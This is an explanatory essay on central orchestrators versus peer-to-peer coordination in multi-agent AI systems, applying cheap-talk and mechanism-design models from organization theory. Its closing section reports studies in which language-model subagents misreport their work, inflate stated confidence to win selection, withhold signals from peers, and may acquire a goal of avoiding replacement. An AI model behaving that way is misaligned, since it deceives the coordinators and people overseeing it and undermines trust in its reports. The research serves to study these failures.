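# Central Orchestrators and Peer-to-Peer Coordination in Multi-Agent AI Systems: What Organization Theory Explains

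## What orchestrated and peer-to-peer systems are

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents, usually built on language models, that work on one task and share information. In an orchestrated, or centralized, system, one agent, the orchestrator, collects what the others have found and directs them. In a peer-to-peer, or decentralized, system, the agents exchange messages as equals and each settles its own part of the work. Managers of large firms have faced the same choice for about a century. Organization theory, the study of how firms and other bodies divide work and authority, has formal models of this choice, and computer scientists have borrowed from the field since about 1980.

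### Agents, context and messages

Writers on AI do not agree on what an agent is. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) uses a minimal definition, under which an agent is any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. In most work on multi-agent systems, an agent is a language model that acts in a loop. A language model alone only produces text. To act, it produces a tool call, which is text that names a function and its parameters (for example, to search files for "orders" or run a test). The surrounding software runs the function and feeds the result back to the model.

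*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of agent architectures by researchers at Google and MIT, expresses this loop in three equations. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which begins with the task description. The model picks an action from that history, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment returns an observation, oₜ = E(aₜ). The software then appends the pair to the history, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ), and the loop repeats. The history is the agent's context, the text the model can read when it chooses its next action. The context window limits the history's length, and the software cuts part of the history once it exceeds that limit. A fact outside the context affects what the agent does only if a tool call or a message brings it in.

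A subagent is an agent that works on one part of a larger task with its own context. Information can pass from one context to another through messages or shared state. A message is text that one agent sends and the software inserts into another agent's context. Shared state is a file, database or task list that several agents can read and write, and its contents enter an agent's context only when that agent reads them.

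Suppose a shop wants a new screen in its phone app where customers can see their past orders. One coding subagent builds the server that supplies the data, and another builds the client, the part that runs on the phone. The server subagent has read the database code and found that any request for more than 100 orders times out, so the best design for the server alone is to send orders in pages of 100. The client subagent has read the app's code and found that the screen must sort a customer's whole history and work without a connection, so the best design for the client alone is to get the complete list in a single reply. Neither has read the code that the other has read. If each relies only on what it has read, the client will treat the first page as the whole history, and a customer with 300 orders will see 100 of them and no error message.

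The client and server would work together if both used pages or both used a complete list. Pages would require the client to fetch every page and combine them into a list, while a complete list would require the server to keep a ready-made copy of each customer's history.

### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues describe an agent system by its agents, the environment they share, a communication topology (who may message whom) and an orchestration policy (how the system arrives at a result). The table lists five arrangements. In it, n is the number of agents, k is the number of steps each may take, and r is the number of rounds an orchestrator runs. The number of rounds of discussion among peers is d in the peer-to-peer system and p in the hybrid system. The last column gives the order of growth, ignoring constant factors.

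| Arrangement | Who may message whom | Who decides | Model calls grow as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody; one context holds everything | The agent | k |
| Independent agents with an aggregator | Each agent to the aggregator only | Each agent, for its own output | nk |
| Orchestrated | The orchestrator and each subagent | The orchestrator | rnk + r |
| Peer-to-peer | Every agent and every other | The agents jointly, or each for its own part | dnk |
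| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each subagent, plus some peers | The orchestrator, with some matters left to peers | rnk + r + p |

A single agent would read both halves of the shop's code and see both the page limit and the offline rule, provided that both halves fit into its context. Independent agents would deliver the broken screen. In Kim and colleagues' setup, an aggregator joins the independent agents' outputs end to end without comparing them, which lets the researchers measure what parallel work achieves without communication.

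The designer of an orchestrator chooses how it combines the subagents' outputs, whether it may override them, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when the work stops. Peer-to-peer systems also vary. In the version that Kim and colleagues test, every agent talks to every other in rounds of debate until they reach a consensus on one answer. The server and client subagents instead need to produce two pieces of code that fit together. A measured result about debate may therefore be weak evidence about negotiation over an interface.

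Weber reports that central control was the more common choice in practice in 2025. The evidence is narrow because it comes from published case studies on one software platform, and popularity is a weak sign of quality. Weber also finds that the coding agents of four major providers share one architecture, in which an agent reasons and acts in a loop and delegates to subagents.

### The same interface, settled twice

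An orchestrator handling the shop's job might split the request into a server part and a client part, then prompt a subagent for each to report constraints before writing any code. The server subagent reports the limit of 100 orders, and the client subagent reports that the screen has to work offline. With both reports in its context, the orchestrator compares the two workable designs and chooses the one that uses pages. It instructs the client subagent to fetch all the pages and store the list on the phone. Both subagents write their code accordingly, and the orchestrator checks that the two parts work together.

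The orchestrator depends on its subagents' reports. If the server subagent reports only "order service ready", the orchestrator cannot detect the problem. Even a full report helps only if the orchestrator recognises that a fact about a database matters to a phone screen. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026), a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, describes this bottleneck with an example from code review. A security subagent finds a flaw in the login system that affects another subagent's analysis of the architecture, and it has to pass the finding through the orchestrator. According to the guide, critical details are often lost in summaries after several such handoffs.

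Under direct negotiation, a setup program gives each subagent its part and a channel to the other. The server subagent proposes sending the order history in pages of 100. The client subagent replies that the screen needs the whole history offline and asks for a single list. The server subagent reports the timeout and offers to store a copy of each history, though this would require extra code and the copy could go out of date. The client subagent then offers to combine the pages itself if every reply includes the total number of orders, so that its code can tell when the list is complete. The server subagent accepts, and each edits its own files.

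An orchestrator could easily have missed the condition about the total, because the need for it shows up only in the stitching code. But negotiation has problems that an orchestrator would solve. Neither subagent can end the exchange if it stalls, or make the other keep to the agreement. They may also agree on a design that saves them both work but serves the shop badly, such as one that downloads ten years of orders over a customer's mobile data plan.

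### Where information flows and where authority sits

The authority to make a given decision is a decision right, whoever has the relevant information. The example contains two decisions, the format the server sends and the format the client expects. The orchestrator holds both rights in the orchestrated version, and each subagent holds one in the negotiated version. Adaptation is the fit of a decision to local conditions: pages suit the database, a complete list suits the phone. Coordination is the fit of the decisions to one another. The two conflict here, because the design that suits each side best, taken alone, breaks the screen. (Kim and colleagues use "coordination" more broadly, for the strategic direction of the agents' work.)

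A designer can let an agent collect information without also letting it make the decisions. An orchestrator without the power to override its subagents still receives every report, but it only relays what it learns, and the subagents choose their own formats. A hybrid system lets subagents share information directly with each other but leaves authority with the orchestrator. For example, the subagents might discuss timeouts and offline use freely, while only the orchestrator chooses the format.

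Anthropic's guide lists five patterns that developers use. In the generator-verifier pattern, one agent writes a draft and another accepts it or returns it with criticism. A verifier without explicit criteria approves nearly everything. The orchestrator-subagent pattern is the orchestrated system described above. Agent teams also have a coordinator, but their workers stay alive across many assignments and build up knowledge of their part of the work. In the message-bus pattern, agents subscribe to topics and a router sends them matching events. Information passes through a central component, but each agent decides how to respond. If the router drops an event, the system fails silently. The shared-state pattern has no coordinator. Every agent reads from and writes to a common store, and if one agent stops, the others carry on. However, agents may duplicate work, and they may keep responding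 to one another's findings indefinitely unless the designer adds a stopping rule.

A pattern's name does not reliably indicate which agents can message each other. In its guide, Anthropic warns that members of an "agent team" cannot easily share intermediate findings, but its documentation for Claude Code, its coding tool, uses the same name for a group whose members share a task list and message one another directly. Anthropic advises developers to start with the orchestrator-subagent pattern, which it says handles the widest range of problems with the least overhead, and to try another if that proves inadequate. It bases this advice on experience with developers and gives no measurements. Working systems often mix patterns, for instance by using an orchestrator for the whole job and shared state for one subtask that needs close collaboration.

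### From General Motors to the Contract Net

The debate over central versus peer-to-peer coordination began with firms. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued in 1977 that a company of many units without a managerial hierarchy is little more than "a federation of autonomous offices", which can cut some costs but cannot provide administrative coordination. Alfred Sloan, the long-time head of General Motors, had taken a different approach. In 1923 he set up a General Technical Committee where engineers from the divisions exchanged information, while each division's general manager kept "absolute control" over its operations. Sloan recalled that the committee most often simply passed information from one member to all. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) opens with this disagreement and builds a model in which either side can be right.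 It refers to the "apparent success" of Sloan's method, a fair caution because General Motors could have prospered for other reasons.

Researchers in distributed AI took up the question around 1980. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, describes a network of computers in which no node has enough information to solve the whole problem. A node with a task to assign broadcasts an announcement that states who is eligible, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Idle nodes rank the announcements they receive and bid. The announcing node picks a bid, sends an award and becomes the manager of that task. The winning bidder becomes its contractor, and may split the work and become a manager in turn. Hierarchies therefore form through negotiation, one task at a time, and no node has a permanent rank. Around the same time, Mark Fox of Carnegie Mellon University surveyed human organizations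 for ways to structure large programs. Fox (1981), in *An Organizational View of Distributed Systems*, treats distributed systems as analogous to human organizations and names task complexity, uncertainty and scarce resources as important factors in how to distribute them.

### Three frictions

The choice between an orchestrated and a peer-to-peer arrangement matters mainly because the server and client subagents pursue different goals, can't fit all the code in their contexts, and use time and tokens to exchange messages. Without these three frictions, each subagent would have every fact, and any of them could pick the best design for the shop.

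Agents in the same system may have different objectives. If its prompt says to keep the server fast and simple, the server subagent is more likely to report that pages are unavoidable, even where a stored copy would do. The founders of distributed AI mostly set this problem aside. *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1980) describes the field's concern as cooperation "between willing entities". Even so, the two sides of Smith's contracts judged them by different standards. In a simulated vehicle-tracking network, managers looked for sensors spread widely over their area, while the sensor nodes looked for the nearest manager. Alonso and colleagues go further and assume that division managers slant their reports in favour of their own divisions. Language-model subagents earn no bonuses, so any such slant has to come from their prompts, their training or the interests of whoever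 deploys them.

Limited context is a reason to divide the job, since one agent may be unable to hold both halves of the code, but it also makes dividing the job risky. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps its whole history in one stream, whereas several agents have to compress what they have seen into messages and lose some of it. The server subagent must judge which of its findings matter to a phone screen whose code it has never read. The orchestrator's context is limited too, and each report it receives leaves less room for the next.

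Communication uses resources. At the 1980 workshop, the scarce resource was bandwidth, and Davis wrote that computing took far fewer resources than communicating. Today's agents can send messages easily, but models use computation to write and read them, and other agents spend time waiting. Anthropic says that agent teams in Claude Code use significantly more tokens (the word fragments that models process) than a single session. Direct messages avoid the detour through an orchestrator, but the number of possible pairs among n agents is n(n − 1)/2, so it grows from one pair for two agents to 45 for ten.

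Economists have usually studied these frictions separately. Team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in a 1972 book, assumes that all members of an organization share the same goal but that sending or processing information takes resources. Alonso and colleagues instead assume that managers can send any message without using resources, but that their goals differ, so recipients have reason to doubt what they are told.

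## A model of when a coordinator beats direct exchange

In the model of a two-division firm by Alonso and colleagues, the only friction is that each manager cares more about their own division than about the other. When the two divisions' decisions have to fit together closely, headquarters outperforms direct exchange only if the managers are strongly biased. As the need for coordination grows, the managers' reports to headquarters become less informative, while their messages to each other become more informative. Two mildly biased managers therefore do better on their own, however much a mismatch would cost. These results are proved for rational managers and apply to AI agents only by analogy, to the extent that the model's assumptions hold.

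### Payoffs, information and authority

Each division i has a decision dᵢ to make and a state θᵢ, the decision that would suit it best if it stood alone. Measured from the highest profit each division could earn, the profits are

π₁ = −(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

π₂ = −(d₂ − θ₂)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

The first term is the division's adaptation loss, and the second is the coordination loss, which both divisions bear. The parameter δ is the need for coordination. At δ = 1, a one-unit gap between the decisions causes each division the same loss as a decision one unit from its own ideal.

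The two states are independent, and each is uniformly distributed on an interval centred on zero. Manager 1 observes only θ₁, manager 2 observes only θ₂, and headquarters observes neither. Manager 1 maximizes λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂, and manager 2 maximizes λπ₂ + (1 − λ)π₁, where the own-task bias λ lies between 1/2 and 1. Headquarters maximizes π₁ + π₂.

Under centralization, both managers send one message to headquarters (vertical communication), which then makes both decisions. Under decentralization, the managers simultaneously send each other one message (horizontal communication), and then each makes their own decision. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending one does not directly affect the sender's payoff, it commits nobody to anything, and the receiver cannot check it. The firm can commit in advance only to who holds the decision rights. It cannot commit to using reports in a particular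 way or to paying for honest ones, so headquarters always makes the decisions that look best after it has read the reports.

### How decisions follow from messages

Let m₁ and m₂ be the receivers' best estimates of θ₁ and θ₂ after the messages. Headquarters minimizes the expected value of (d₁ − θ₁)² + (d₂ − θ₂)² + 2δ(d₁ − d₂)². Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

d₁ − m₁ + 2δ(d₁ − d₂) = 0

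d₂ − m₂ − 2δ(d₁ − d₂) = 0

Adding these equations shows that d₁ + d₂ = m₁ + m₂, and subtracting them shows that d₁ − d₂ = (m₁ − m₂)/(1 + 4δ). Hence

d₁ = γm₁ + (1 − γ)m₂, with γ = (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ)

and d₂ has the same form with m₁ and m₂ exchanged. With no need for coordination, γ is 1 and each division gets the decision that suits it. As δ grows, γ falls towards 1/2 and headquarters imposes the same compromise on both.

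Under decentralization, manager 1 knows θ₁ exactly but has to guess d₂. The best choice satisfies λ(d₁ − θ₁) + δ(d₁ − E[d₂]) = 0, so

d₁ = (λθ₁ + δE[d₂])/(λ + δ)

Manager 2 reasons in the same way. Solving the two conditions together gives

d₁ = λθ₁/(λ + δ) + [δ/(λ + δ)] × [δm₁ + (λ + δ)m₂]/(λ + 2δ)

The estimate m₁ appears here even though manager 1 knows the true θ₁, because manager 2 acts on m₁ and manager 1 has to anticipate that. If λ = 1/2 and the messages are fully informative, the managers make the same decisions headquarters would. With a larger λ, they put too much weight on local conditions.

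### Why managers exaggerate

A variant of the shop's order screen shows the incentive. The two decisions are how many orders per reply the server sends and how many the client expects, both measured from a default of 400. The server's code works best at 300, so θ₁ = −100, and the default suits the client. Here δ = 1 and λ = 1, so the server subagent counts only its own result.

If an orchestrator in the role of headquarters learns the truth, it sets the server to 340 orders and the client to 360. The server's loss is 40² + 20² = 2,000. Had the orchestrator believed that the server worked best at 250, it would have chosen 310 and 340, and the server's loss would have been 10² + 30² = 1,000. No other belief would serve the server better. In general, manager 1 gains most if headquarters believes the state to be (1 + b_C)θ₁, where

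b_C = (2λ − 1)δ/(λ + δ)

In direct exchange, a truthful server would lead the client to choose about 367. The server would gain most if the client believed its best size to be 100, because the client would then move all the way to 300, where the server has no loss at all. The ideal belief is now (1 + b_D)θ₁, where

b_D = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ)/(λ(1 − λ) + δ)

In this example b_C is 0.5 and b_D is 2, so the server has far more reason to exaggerate to the client than to the orchestrator. The orchestrator gives the server's result half the weight, while the client gives it none.

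As the need for coordination (δ) rises, headquarters responds less to each division's own conditions, so a manager has to overstate them more to get the same decision. A peer responds more, because the peer also suffers from a mismatch, so a manager needs to overstate less. For λ = 1, the incentive to overstate to headquarters, b_C = δ/(1 + δ), rises from 0 towards 1, while the incentive to overstate to a peer, b_D = (1 + δ)/δ, falls towards 1.

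### How much information survives

Receivers who know about this incentive discount what they read, and senders who expect the discount exaggerate further. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out where this leads. In equilibrium, the better-informed party in effect reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in one of the proofs and corrected them; the theorem stands.)

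*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for the standard example, in which the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and the sender always wants an action b higher than the receiver's ideal. Each interval must be 4b longer than the one before it. With b = 0.12, only two intervals fit, so the sender can credibly report only whether the state is above or below 0.26.

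Given such coarse reports, the receiver may prefer to let the sender decide. With b = 0.12, a receiver who decides on the basis of the report has an expected squared error of about 0.035. If the sender decides, the receiver has a constant error of 0.12, which gives a squared error of 0.0144. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal prefers to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Alonso and colleagues add a second informed party, whose decision has to fit the first party's.

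In their model the incentive to exaggerate is proportional to the state and disappears at θ = 0, which allows infinitely many intervals. Let a be a boundary between two intervals. A manager whose state is exactly a has to be indifferent between reporting the interval on either side, and the receiver's estimates for those intervals are their midpoints. Since the loss is quadratic, the manager's ideal belief (1 + b)a lies halfway between the midpoints:

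(aᵢ₋₁ + 2aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/4 = (1 + b)aᵢ

In the equilibrium with the highest total profits, each boundary is the same fraction r of the next one out, and the condition becomes r + 1/r = 2 + 4b. Intervals are very short near zero and long at the extremes. For λ = δ = 1, headquarters can learn that a positive state lies between 27 and 100 per cent of its highest possible value, or between 7 and 27 per cent, and so on toward zero. The top interval in a message to a peer is wider, running from 10 to 100 per cent.

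The share of the variance that a message leaves unreported follows from r. An interval of length ℓ leaves a variance of ℓ²/12, and averaging over all the intervals gives S = (1 − r)²/[4(1 + r + r²)]. Dividing top and bottom by r and substituting for r + 1/r yields

S = b/(3 + 4b)

S is zero when the manager has no reason to exaggerate. It approaches 1/4 as b grows without limit, and in that limit the message reveals only whether the state is positive or negative. *Communication and behavior in organizations* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2019) reports an experiment on such communication. Its supplement gives residual variances from the model, which agree with this formula at λ = 1.

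### What a greater need for coordination does

Expected losses depend on S and on the quality of the decisions. Per unit of total variance (the variance of θ₁ plus that of θ₂), they are

L_C = A_C + (1 − A_C)S_C, with A_C = 2δ/(1 + 4δ)

L_D = A_D + B_D S_D, with A_D = 2δ(λ² + δ)/(λ + 2δ)² and B_D = δ²(4λ³ + 6λ²δ + 2δ² − λ²)/[(λ + δ)²(λ + 2δ)²]

A_C is the first-best loss, which remains even if headquarters knows everything, because the divisions' needs differ. Any additional loss comes from poor information under centralization, and from both poor information and biased decisions under decentralization. The table applies these formulas to a mild and an extreme bias.

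| Bias λ | Need δ | Unreported to headquarters | Unreported to a peer | First-best loss | Centralized loss | Decentralized loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 0.2500 | 0.2575 | 0.2542 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.4000 | 0.4119 | 0.4101 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 0.4878 | 0.5022 | 0.5019 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 5.3% | 21.7% | 0.2500 | 0.2895 | 0.2957 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.0% | 18.2% | 0.4000 | 0.4600 | 0.5000 |
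| 1 | 10 | 13.7% | 14.9% | 0.4878 | 0.5580 | 0.5721 |

Headquarters always gets better reports than the managers get from each other, but the gap narrows as δ rises. At δ = 1 and λ = 0.55, the loss from poor adaptation is 0.333 under centralization and 0.311 under decentralization, while the loss from poor coordination is 0.078 and 0.099, respectively. The managers' better use of local knowledge slightly outweighs their worse coordination. If λ is 1 instead, decentralization reduces the adaptation loss from 0.388 to 0.227 but raises the coordination loss from 0.072 to 0.273, so centralization is clearly better.

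Alonso and colleagues prove more generally that centralization does better only when both the bias and δ are large. If λ lies between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.607), decentralization does better at every finite δ above zero. At 17/28, a manager gives their own division about one and a half times the weight of the other. If δ is above zero but below about 0.193, decentralization does better whatever the bias. At δ = 1, centralization does better once λ passes about 0.657, where a manager gives their own division nearly twice the weight of the other. The two structures perform equally when λ = 1/2 or δ = 0, and their losses converge as δ grows without limit.

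The surprising part of this result makes little practical difference. At λ = 0.55 and δ = 1, decentralization reduces the loss by 0.0018, or about 0.4 per cent of the total. That is about 15 per cent of the loss that better information could have avoided, but most of the loss is unavoidable. Decentralization's advantage at δ = 1 peaks at about 0.002, near λ = 0.58, and at δ = 10 the table shows an advantage of only about 0.0002. Its advantage is larger when the decisions hardly depend on each other, reaching about 0.008 at δ = 0.1 and λ = 1. Centralization's advantage at λ = δ = 1 is 0.04, more than twenty times decentralization's advantage at λ = 0.55 and δ = 1. So a designer who faces a substantial need for coordination and doesn't know λ risks less by centralizing.

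Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that tests these predictions, but they offer two company histories as informal support. Before 1918, General Motors paid division managers a share of their own division's profits, whatever the corporation earned. The company later introduced a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to the whole, which Sloan considered almost as important as the committees in making decentralization work. In the early 1990s, the exploration division of British Petroleum split into almost 50 semi-autonomous units, whose leaders at first focused on their own results. It then set up peer groups and began to reward and promote people for helping other units too. In both companies, λ (managers' bias toward their own division) fell at about the same time as communication improved, so we cannot separate the effects of the two changes using these histories.

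### When the designer can set the bias

A firm that could choose λ freely would set it to 1/2, and the choice of structure would no longer matter. Alonso and colleagues assume that it cannot, mainly because managers who get no extra reward from their own division's success have less reason to work hard for it. This reason does not apply to AI subagents, which work without bonuses. A designer who writes all the prompts can give the server and client subagents the same goal, a screen that works for customers, and tell each to weigh problems on the other side as heavily as its own.

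If a common instruction sets λ = 1/2 for every agent, the model gives no reason to prefer either structure. The choice then depends on frictions the model leaves out, such as delay. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) analyses delay as a choice between a broader view of the system and a more recent one. But a common instruction does not guarantee λ = 1/2. A subagent that sees only the server's tests may still favour the server, and experiments are needed to establish how often agents favour their own part despite a common instruction. When the agents belong to different companies, nobody can set λ for all of them.

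Alonso and colleagues note that headquarters, which corresponds to the orchestrator, need not be perfectly impartial, and that the results stay qualitatively similar if it weighs the two divisions unequally. But giving both decision rights to one of the divisions does worse than letting the divisions decide one after the other, which counts against making the server subagent the orchestrator of its own job.

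### When messages are not cheap talk

An orchestrator can often check a report. If the server subagent says that requests for more than 100 orders time out, the orchestrator can test this by requesting 200. Perfect checking sets S to zero, which removes any reason to decentralize. At δ = 1, centralized losses fall to the first best of 0.40, while decentralized losses fall only to 0.4006 for λ = 0.55 and 0.4444 for λ = 1, because the agents still choose with a bias. But checking uses computation and context, and some claims are hard to test, such as how difficult a piece of code will be to maintain.

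Language models may also exaggerate in a way that loses little information. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight models in the role of the sender in Crawford and Sobel's standard example, with the bias and the payoffs written into the prompt, and logged 39,569 calls. The models tended to state the true number plus their bias, rather than the coarse intervals that theory predicts. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale where 1 means full revelation and 0 means none, the messages scored between 0.82 and 0.96, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 in the most informative equilibrium. The pooled scores leave out one model that often broke the required format. A receiver that has learned the bias can subtract it and recover the true number almost exactly.

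If subagents reported to an orchestrator in this way, S would be close to zero and centralization would be at least as good at any λ. The test only partly supports this conclusion. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' past messages, and vague reports to such a receiver would have lowered the sender's own payoff, so the study does not show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender. When the researchers supplied the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, while the other four almost never did. So at least some models can report strategically when the prompt guides them to. A real orchestrator also may not know how biased each subagent is, in which case it could not subtract the bias from the reports.

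### Binding the orchestrator in advance

The result also depends on the firm's inability to commit to how it will use reports. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, uses the revelation principle to explain why this matters. The principle concerns a trustworthy mediator that receives a confidential report from each person and recommends an action to each. For any equilibrium of rational behaviour in any institution, this mediator can follow a plan that produces the same outcome and makes it best for each person to report honestly and follow the recommendation.

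The proof is constructive, and the two-division model illustrates it. A committed headquarters asks both managers for their exact states. It works out which interval each would have reported to the other under decentralization, then which decisions they would have made, and orders those decisions. Manager 1 has no reason to lie, because manager 1 could have brought about the same outcome under decentralization and chose not to. At λ = 0.55 and δ = 1, headquarters now achieves the decentralized loss of 0.4101 rather than 0.4119. It could also reproduce its own uncommitted result, so the best binding rule does at least as well as the better of the two structures. To follow such a rule, headquarters must sometimes give an order it would prefer to change after reading the reports.

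Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, states the conditions for this argument: the principal can commit to a comprehensive contract, communication and complexity are free, and the agents do not collude. Under those conditions, theory does not easily explain why firms give managers any authority.

An AI designer can meet the commitment condition more easily than a firm can. If the orchestrator is an ordinary program, its code can fix how it turns reports into decisions, so nobody has to trust its later judgment. If it is a language model that reads the reports and then decides, a rule in its prompt binds it only as far as it reliably follows the prompt. The subagents also need accurate expectations about the rule, because the argument for honesty depends on how they expect their reports to be used. The condition of free communication holds less well, because full reports use up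 the orchestrator's context. For a software project, it may also be impossible to write a rule that covers every combination of reports.

Participants may report honestly to a mediator only if their reports stay confidential. In Myerson's example, a seller and a buyer each tell a mediator how eager they are to trade, and honesty is a best reply as long as neither knows the other's report. A seller who first learns that the buyer is eager can expect $66.67 from pretending to be reluctant and only $50 from telling the truth. Subagents could face the same temptation if they read one another's reports on a shared task list before filing their own.

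A designer can also commit to an information policy and leave the decisions to the agents. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two biased workers who communicate through an AI assistant that knows the overall state of the project. The firm decides what the assistant will disclose before the workers report. When the need for coordination is weak, a vaguer disclosure can keep the workers honest about their preferences, but it makes the forecast less precise. The firm's best policy in this case can leave both workers worse off than if they had talked directly without the project information. When the need for coordination is strong, the firm prefers to disclose everything and have the workers report only facts, because a worker who learns a colleague's preferences will accommodate them in ways that hurt the firm. A human go-between with the same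 information and the same commitment could play the AI assistant's role.

Full transparency is not always best in related models either. *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel, 2023) studies a designer who observes a common state, asks the players for their private information and sells them recommendations. When the players are very uncertain about one another, the optimal recommendations follow a fixed linear rule and reveal only part of the underlying information.

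### One round, two equals, simultaneous decisions

Alonso and colleagues allow one round of messages. They acknowledge that further rounds can make new outcomes possible even when only one side has private information, and that the best protocol was unknown even for the simplest cheap-talk game. AI agents usually exchange many messages. The server and client subagents in the shop example needed several, and the client stated its condition about the total number of orders only in reply to an offer. The model's figures for unreported variance are therefore a poor guide to what agents would convey in such a conversation.

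Simultaneous decisions are also unusual among coding agents. If the server subagent commits its code first, the client subagent has to adapt to it. In the model, the leader follows its own conditions more closely because it knows the follower will adjust, and the follower has more reason to exaggerate before the leader moves. As a result, centralization outperforms decentralization at any λ above 1/2 once δ is large enough, which reverses the most striking part of the symmetric result. Decentralization is still better for any given δ if the bias is small enough, and it performs better when the leader has more private information than the follower. This suggests giving the first move to the subagent with the least predictable constraints.

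Unequal divisions weaken the result in a similar way. If coordination matters greatly to one division, or to two divisions of different sizes, centralization performs better for any λ above 1/2. When the bias is small, decentralization still performs better as long as the divisions do not differ too much in size. These extensions all concern two divisions, and the proofs do not establish that the thresholds would hold for ten agents, where each has nine others to persuade.

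Many AI systems also lie between the two structures the model compares. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats central control and full delegation as the ends of a range, with settings for how much work to delegate at a time and how to route each piece. In its experiments, settings at or near one end of the range worked best for some tasks but not for others.

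## When subagents want different things

Copies of one language model share weights and tend to act alike in similar contexts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents on one model that began building a game at the same moment, 18 of which gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies pursue different goals mainly when their prompts, training or users differ.

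### Where divergent objectives come from

Two users can give two agents conflicting instructions, even if neither instruction looks wrong on its own. Each agent then does what its user asked. A narrow role prompt can unintentionally cause a similar conflict, for example by telling the server subagent only to keep the server fast. A better prompt may be enough to fix this.

Training can make the bias harder to remove. If a developer rewards the server subagent when the server's tests pass and the client subagent when the client's tests pass, each learns a policy with an own-task bias λ close to 1. A later prompt to consider the good of the whole system then has to work against that training.

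Conflicting goals are harder to correct when subagents serve different users, because each subagent is supposed to favour its own user, at least up to a point. A patient might reasonably object to a booking agent that gave every other caller equal weight.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes analysing a supervisor and its subagents as economists analyse an employer and its staff. In this analysis, problems arise only when a subagent has both private information and goals that conflict with the supervisor's. Subagents always have private information, because the supervisor doesn't see their whole context or, usually, their reasoning. They may also misreport their actions, as when a subagent claims to have tested thoroughly after running two tests. The conflicting goals can include ones that nobody assigned,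 such as avoiding replacement, which a model might acquire in training. The evidence the paper cites for such goals comes largely from simulations that threatened a model with replacement. In the experiments below, researchers assigned the conflicting goals or payoffs themselves.

### Do agents exaggerate?

The two-division model predicts that biased agents will overstate their private information, and more so to a peer than to a coordinator. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the part about coordinators. Six agents each offered material in answer to a web query and stated how likely it was to be relevant, and a coordinator selected the two with the highest stated confidence. The researchers held each agent's material, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same model to report again under different payoffs. When the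 payoff rewarded selection, reported confidence was 0.218 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than under a neutral request, and 95.8 per cent of eligible agents crossed the selection cutoff.

Adding a penalty for inaccuracy reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still crossed. The penalty is ηx², where x is the size of the overstatement and η is the weight on accuracy, while an agent gets the full benefit, b, as soon as it is selected. An agent therefore gains by overstating just enough to be selected whenever b > ηx², which is always true if it is close enough to the cutoff.

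Zhou and colleagues also tried a rule that first cancels the benefit of selection and then scores accuracy. The agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. Under this rule, their reports differed from their initial confidence by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.325 under the accuracy penalty alone. The rule works only if the designer knows what selection is worth to each agent. If that benefit comes only from the designer's prompts, it is simpler not to reward selection at all.

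A second experiment, in *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026), found much less distortion. It simulated a trading firm in which a founder, a manager and two competing traders all ran on Llama-3.3-70B. The traders misreported their positions to the manager in 23 of 1,200 decisions when a fixed rule set their budgets, and in 4 of 1,200 when the manager divided the capital based on their reports. They were a little less open with each other than with the manager. Under the fixed rule, the rate at which one trader withheld a useful market signal from the other rose from 1.7 to 6.1 per cent when the founder applied pressure. When the manager divided the capital, the rates were 3.3 per cent without pressure and 4.1 per cent with it, too close to tell apart.

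The two studies may differ because of what their agents had to say. Zhou and colleagues told their agents what selection was worth and asked for a confidence level, which is easy to inflate without stating anything plainly false. A trader in the other study would have had to misstate a fact, and nothing in the simulation guaranteed that lying would benefit the trader. In the cheap-talk test by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, models stated the truth plus their bias, and stressing payoff rather than honesty in the prompt made almost no difference.

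None of these experiments varies the need for coordination, or has an agent report the same private fact to a coordinator in one condition and to a peer in another. They therefore do not test the model's central prediction, which is that agents exaggerate more to peers than to a coordinator, and that this gap narrows as coordination becomes more important.

### Three languages for one backend

Agents that share a machine can do more than slant their reports. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment, prompted by behaviour it had seen in real use, in which three copies of one Claude model had to migrate the same Python backend, each to a different language. Each agent had its own virtual machine, the backend was on a fourth, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

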